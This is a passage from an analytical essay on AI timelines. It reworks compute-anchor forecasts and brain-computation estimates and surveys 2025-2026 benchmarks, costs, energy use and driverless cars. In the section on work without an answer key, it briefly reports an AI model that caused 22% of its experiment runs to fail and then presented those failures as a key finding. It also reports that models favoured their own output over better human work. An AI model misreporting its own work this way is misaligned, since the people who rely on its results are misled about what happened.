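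The medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 3.6-fold growth a year, reaching it takes 20 years, until 2040. Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to higher anchors. At 10.7-fold growth a year, reaching the anchor takes 11 years, until 2031. Crox's corrected model gives 2030.

The faster trend may not last another five years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take the largest training run from 10^27 to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in that time. On Rubin chips doing 16-bit arithmetic, a run that size would need over 200 gigawatts for 100 days. Lower precision and better chips would greatly reduce the power needed, but enough electricity might still not be available in time. Algorithms would then have to improve even faster to compensate.

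Fast growth in training compute also makes forecast dates less sensitive to the brain estimate. Cotra estimates that a model that does ten times as much computation per second needs about 100 times as much to train, because it also needs more data. If training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that delays the model by only about two years. But if the brain does 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it might, the same rule multiplies the training requirement by 10^12, and the current trend is unlikely to continue long enough to cover that.

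Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was mostly sound and that one bad number made its predicted date wrong. He admits that the anchors look strange but argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the predicted date. He isn't sure whether this was good design or luck.

A critic replied the same month, arguing that if a method produces absurd results at both ends, their cancelling out is no reason to trust the middle. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two, but not when the guesser has no idea what one of the quantities is. The critic also thought Alexander had underrated a change in method. Since 2024, developers have got much better results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 used perhaps 2.5 times as much training computation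 as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Cotra's model did not account for this change, and Yudkowsky had warned that something like it would happen. The critic judged that Yudkowsky had been closer on the date itself.

Alexander mentions the change but considers it too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. One could count it as algorithmic progress and keep Cotra's framework, but the framework would not have helped anyone predict it. The change also moves some of the cost from training to use, so a model that runs for long enough on a task may cost more than a person doing the same task.

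The critic is right that the original forecast deserves little credit for its date. But most of the error came from a measurement of software progress, not from an estimate of the brain, so it is weak evidence against comparing machines with brains. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people in AI now expect, but it isn't a success for the method yet because AGI hasn't arrived.

### Learning from less data

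Machines still need far more data than people. Cotra calculates that GPT-3's training text, 300 billion tokens, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

The comparison understates how much more text GPT-3 was trained on than a person reads, because nobody reads day and night for 32 years. Someone who reads four words a second for two hours a day reads about 260 million words in 25 years. GPT-3's training tokens come to roughly 225 billion words, more than 800 times as many.

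Some of the gap may exist because the count leaves out what children learn from sight, sound and touch. If the senses supply even a million useful bits a second, they supply 10^15 bits over a billion seconds, compared with about 5 × 10^12 in GPT-3's training text. But people born blind learn to speak without visual data, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

Evolution also gives babies a head start. It has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. An equivalent head start would be easy to store on a chip, but nobody knows what it should contain, and evolution took a very long time to produce the one babies have.

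Chirimuuta mentions that animals and artificial networks learn at different rates, as a sign that the networks leave out something important about brains. They probably do, but the difference is much better evidence about the learning method than about what the learner is made of. How many examples a program needs depends on its learning rule, its starting point and the examples themselves. The same program on a different chip may take more time or electricity, but it will need the same number of examples. The 44-fold reduction on AlexNet's task, which was in computation rather than data, also came from better methods and not from a new material.

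The substrate could still matter if the brain's learning method were very expensive to run on chips. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) connects this question to Cotra's work, because the lifetime anchor is the natural anchor for a machine that learns as people do. Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. At the H100 rental price and utilisation used earlier, the same amount of computation now costs about $760,000. The table gives the cost of running the computation a brain does during childhood, for different estimates of how much the brain computes.

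| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | One childhood (FLOP) | Cost on rented H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | $760,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $76 million |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | $760 billion |

Across the upper half of Carlsmith's range, AI companies could easily afford to raise a machine this way, and would be stopped only because nobody knows how. At 10^21 FLOP/s, they might be unable to afford it even if they knew how.

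Needing so much data is also less of a handicap than it sounds, because a model does its 100 lifetimes of reading once and every copy can use what it learned. The need matters more when the data don't exist yet. Nobody has recorded 100 lifetimes of nurses lifting patients. A new employee can also learn how a particular office works in a few weeks, from far fewer examples than a model would need if it were trained the way GPT-3 was.

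## What AI systems now do, and what their work costs

The abilities and running costs of today's AI models are a more direct test of the four positions than any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

### Proofs, software and freelance projects

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

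A month earlier, an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. Even if the allegation is true, the model still had to find the proof.

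METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

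The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

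The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work closer to ordinary employment. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as no worse than the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model now meets it on 41.3%, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

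### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

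*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some basic mistakes by AI models. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear.

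Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

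METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction works, so a model has much less feedback to learn from.

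This may also explain why time horizons look shorter inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. These gaps make it risky to infer from a 27-hour horizon that a model can do 27 hours of somebody's actual job, though they don't prove that METR measured anything wrongly, because the tasks were different.

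On some tasks, the gap between how well AI systems do on tests and how useful they are at work is narrowing. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. An employee can hand over a task once a model reliably meets all its requirements, but a model that meets 82% of them may save little time if somebody has to find and fix the rest.

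### Driverless cars and robots

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week in American cities without a driver. Sceptics for years cited driverless cars as an unfulfilled promise of AI, but a service of this size is hard to call a failure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) describes an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars operate.

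The cars still have trouble with unusual situations, and a car that is much safer than a person on average can still do something no sensible driver would do. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls. These incidents resemble Sanders's 2023 example of a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car.

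Driving also suits machines better than most physical jobs do, because a car doesn't have to handle objects. Robots that do are harder to judge. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the test itself, using simulated robots. Real objects slip, bend and break in ways that a simulator may get wrong, and a real failure, such as a patient's fall, can't be undone. The score also doesn't account for the price of the robot.

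### What a finished task costs

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared AI with people who do the work for a living. Mercor, which recruits experts to help AI companies train and test models, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of the tasks in its accounting benchmark. On four tasks, the accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, finished each in under ten minutes and cost a tenth as much as the accountants.

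Mercor has a stake in results like this. The tasks were also well defined, and since licensed accountants averaged only 37% on them, they may not be much like accountants' normal work. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that digital hardware must cost more than people for every kind of skilled office work.

When a model often fails, the price of an attempt matters less than what happens afterwards. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 and took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Suppose a client tries an AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. The client saves money if

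cost of the attempt and of checking it < chance of success × $200

At a 2.5% success rate, the limit is $5, which is hardly enough to pay someone to start checking the work. At 41.3%, it is about $83. If checking costs $25, $58 is left for the AI, enough for 1.45 million tokens of output at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million (ignoring the smaller charges for input). This assumes the model is as likely to succeed on a $200 project as on any other, which may be too optimistic if more expensive projects are harder.

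The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

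The price of matching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. One reader replied that the price of finished work should fall much more slowly, because it includes the cost of retries and of a person to approve the result. Another pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be covering part of the cost. Both objections are reasonable, but neither could account for a 700-fold drop in 18 months.

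### Why the hardest tasks are expensive

New AI abilities are often too expensive to use at first, but their cost can fall quickly. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on visual puzzles, estimated that a preview of o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle when it scored 88% in December 2024. That was about 900 times what the foundation had paid people, which was about $5 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about twice what people were paid.

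In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates an hourly wage for AI by dividing what a model costs on a task by the hours a person would need for it. From METR's data on models up to 2025, Ord finds moderate evidence that this wage was rising for the longest tasks each new model could do, and that for some models it was approaching what people earn. If so, longer time horizons come partly from spending more, and a model that can do a long task won't necessarily do it for less than a person would charge.

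Ord's finding is compatible with the falling prices, because Roodman and Bye track a fixed level of ability over time, while Ord looks at the newest level each year. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, even though its tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's.

A high price may therefore delay AI's use in a job by much less than it seems. If AI costs ten times a worker's wage for a task today and its price falls 13-fold a year, the price will match the wage in about 11 months. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would take 18 months. Even a machine that costs $1 million an hour, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, would cost $25 an hour after about four years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. That last calculation is unreliable because *The plunging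 price of thought* (Roodman 2026) has price data only for levels of ability that already exist. But prices have been falling as much in a year or two as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from 15 years of better hardware.

### How much energy the work takes

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. If the answer saves somebody more than 43 seconds of thought, Gemini has used less energy than the brain would have.

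Google's figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. It leaves out training, the networks that carry the answer, and the user's device. Counting only the active AI chips would give 0.10 watt-hours. Google's figure is a median for text prompts, so a long video or a day of programming could use far more.

Including training can noticeably raise the energy used per prompt. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the outside estimate for GPT-5, would take about 43 gigawatt-hours on Rubin chips at 20% of their rated 16-bit speed. Spread over a billion prompts a day for a year, that adds 0.12 watt-hours a prompt, half of Google's figure for answering one. With a tenth as many prompts, training would use five times as much energy as answering them.

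Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a long agent task on the newest models, but the price gives a rough upper limit on the energy used. A day's work at $25 an hour costs $200 in wages. If the AI costs a tenth of that, as in Barton's study, and the whole $20 goes on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it buys 7.3 chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the task would use about 10 kilowatt-hours. Actual use is probably lower, because the price also has to cover staff and profit.

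The table compares this with a person, and each row counts more of the energy used than the row before. The person's body uses 85 watts, the resting figure from the first section.

| What the comparison includes | Person (kWh per day's work) | AI agent (kWh per day-long task) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The brain for eight hours, or the chips and cooling | 0.16 | 10 |
| The whole body for eight hours | 0.68 | 10 |
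| The whole body all week, divided by five working days | 2.9 | 10 |
| The same plus 25 years of growing up, or a share of training | 4.6 | 11 |

The last row spreads the person's first 25 years over a 40-year career, and the AI's training run of 10^27 FLOP over a billion tasks of this size. If the model did only 100 million such tasks, the AI's total would be 19 kilowatt-hours.

So the agent may use over 60 times as much energy as the brain, but only two or three times as much as the person. Even the last row leaves out the energy used to grow, ship and cook the person's food, which can be several times the energy the food contains, as well as the energy used to commute and heat offices. On the AI's side, the table omits the energy used by chip manufacturing, failed training runs, and the person who checks the result. With all of this included, either the agent or the person could use less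 energy.

The electricity for the agent's task costs about $1, while the worker's wages are $200. If the company spent the full $200 renting H100s, the AI would cost no more than the worker, even though the task would use 102 kilowatt-hours, more than 600 times what the brain uses in eight hours.

### What these results do to the four positions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computation fits the evidence worst. On their own assumption about usable speed, $20 of H100 time supplies about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A brain working for eight hours would do about the same amount at Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. At their estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, it would do 100,000 to a million times as much. Any day's work that an AI can do for $20 therefore takes a tiny fraction of the computation they attribute to the brain.

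Their forecast for 2043 has not been refuted, because it also covers tasks AI can't yet do. Those tasks may need far more computation than the ones AI can already do. If so, the average cost of replacing a worker could stay high even as most individual tasks become cheap.

The cars at the construction closure and GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment are good examples of the failures that Landgrebe and Smith expect in unfamiliar situations. But the score on projects in many different fields rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which doesn't look like the effect of a permanent barrier. Their argument would be stronger if scores on varied work had stopped rising.

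The abilities of current AI systems don't refute Chirimuuta's conclusion, because it is only about human-like AGI. She could also point out that today's networks have poor judgement and learn slowly on the job. But the material they run on may not be the cause. If later models acquire good judgement while running on the same kind of chip, the chemistry of neurons can't have been what was missing. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 at freelance work because the model was new, without any switch to living tissue or a similar material.

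All of these results, including the proofs, are consistent with Lucas's and Penrose's views. The results now directly support the forecasters' weaker assumption, that some affordable program can do the brain's tasks in its own way, for well-defined accounting, much programming and some freelance work. The forecasters still have to extrapolate to research that needs taste, and they have very little evidence from which to extrapolate to nursing.
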